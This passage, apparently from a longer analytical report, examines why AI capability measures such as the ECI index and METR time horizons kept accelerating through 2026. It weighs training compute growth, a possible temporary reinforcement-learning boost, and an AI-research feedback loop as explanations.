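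The surge of 2023 could have contributed to the acceleration of 2024, because companies need months to install chips and train models on them, but it does not fit the following years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each natural log unit of training compute adds 6.5 ECI points. At that rate, sixfold annual growth in compute adds 11.6 points a year, and 2.5-fold growth adds 6.0. If training compute had grown in line with new chips, the index's annual gain should have fallen by more than 5 points. Instead, the index kept rising by about 15 points a year until mid-2026.

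New chips are only a rough guide to training compute, because companies also keep using their old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest data centre's capacity has grown at about the same rate, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. These rates are high, but steady growth would keep the ECI on a straight line, which would steepen only if growth sped up.

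Companies can also use their existing chips differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. A company could therefore make its final training runs several times larger without buying more chips. It could also shift computing from other kinds of training to reinforcement learning, which might speed up progress for a few years.

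### Was the speed-up temporary?

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that reinforcement learning may have produced such a temporary speed-up. METR's time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' spending on computing.

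Suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, while the compute it uses for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year. Reinforcement learning's share would be 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. A fourth year at the same pace would take it to 123%, so reinforcement learning compute would have to slow until it grew little faster than the total.

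The speed-up would still have a lasting effect. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times as long.

METR's measurements allow a rough test of the forecast. The table projects one year ahead from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025.

| Path | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 54 hours |
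| Doubling time rises steadily from 3.5 to 7 months | 26 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours |
| METR's result for the newest models | About 40 hours |

An immediate return to the old pace looks unlikely, but a gradual slowdown is still possible, because a single horizon estimate can be wrong by a factor of two and METR added new tasks during the year. Progress was faster than Cotra expected in January, when she gave about a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year.

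The best early evidence for a slowdown came from horizons at 80% success. A reader of the forum post observed that these horizons had risen quickly up to OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, and then seemed to return to their earlier slope. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still close to that slope in early 2026, even though its 50% horizon had jumped. Another reader said some METR staff thought measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

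Naam reports a similar pattern in real work at OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that its agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. AI's ability to complete longer tasks some of the time might therefore be improving faster than its reliability at them.

The main measures do not show the predicted slowdown. METR's latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, is almost the same as the 3.5 months in the forum post, and the ECI record in November was above its trend. But the forecast allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, so it could still be right.

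In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalled arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 in 2024, and saw no very large jumps despite much larger training runs. More reinforcement learning may have sped up progress, but by less than those arguments suggested.

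### What a feedback loop could add

Easy checking and companies' choice of training tasks can explain most of the order in which capabilities improved, without any help from AI in research. The best argument for a feedback loop is that these two factors do not fully explain the pace of progress. Growth in new chips has slowed and the boost from reinforcement learning should be fading, but progress has continued at least as fast as before. At Anthropic, the pace seems to have roughly doubled, and METR guessed that AI was now the main cause.

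That result led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts of when a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

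Faster growth in computing is unlikely to explain Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, the difference would account for only about 2 ECI points a year. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had risen by about 14 points a year on the company's own index.

AI companies have also been using much more AI in their research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies could therefore give agents far more work even as growth in new chips slowed. However, these figures don't measure how much AI contributes to the research.

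The case for a feedback loop is weaker as an explanation of the order. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, where reinforcement learning should help most. A feedback loop would be easier to distinguish from the effects of training and spending if research judgement or management also sped up without new training tasks or more computing power.

AI could also create a feedback loop by making more tasks checkable. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the main bottleneck was producing more training tasks without lowering their quality, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design them. AI would then be speeding up its own development, but the gains would appear in the same order as if people had built the tasks. Distinguishing these cases would require records of who or what built the tasks. In November 2026, people probably still had to do the hardest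 part of this work, since METR's staff had found none of AI's designs for new tests useful.
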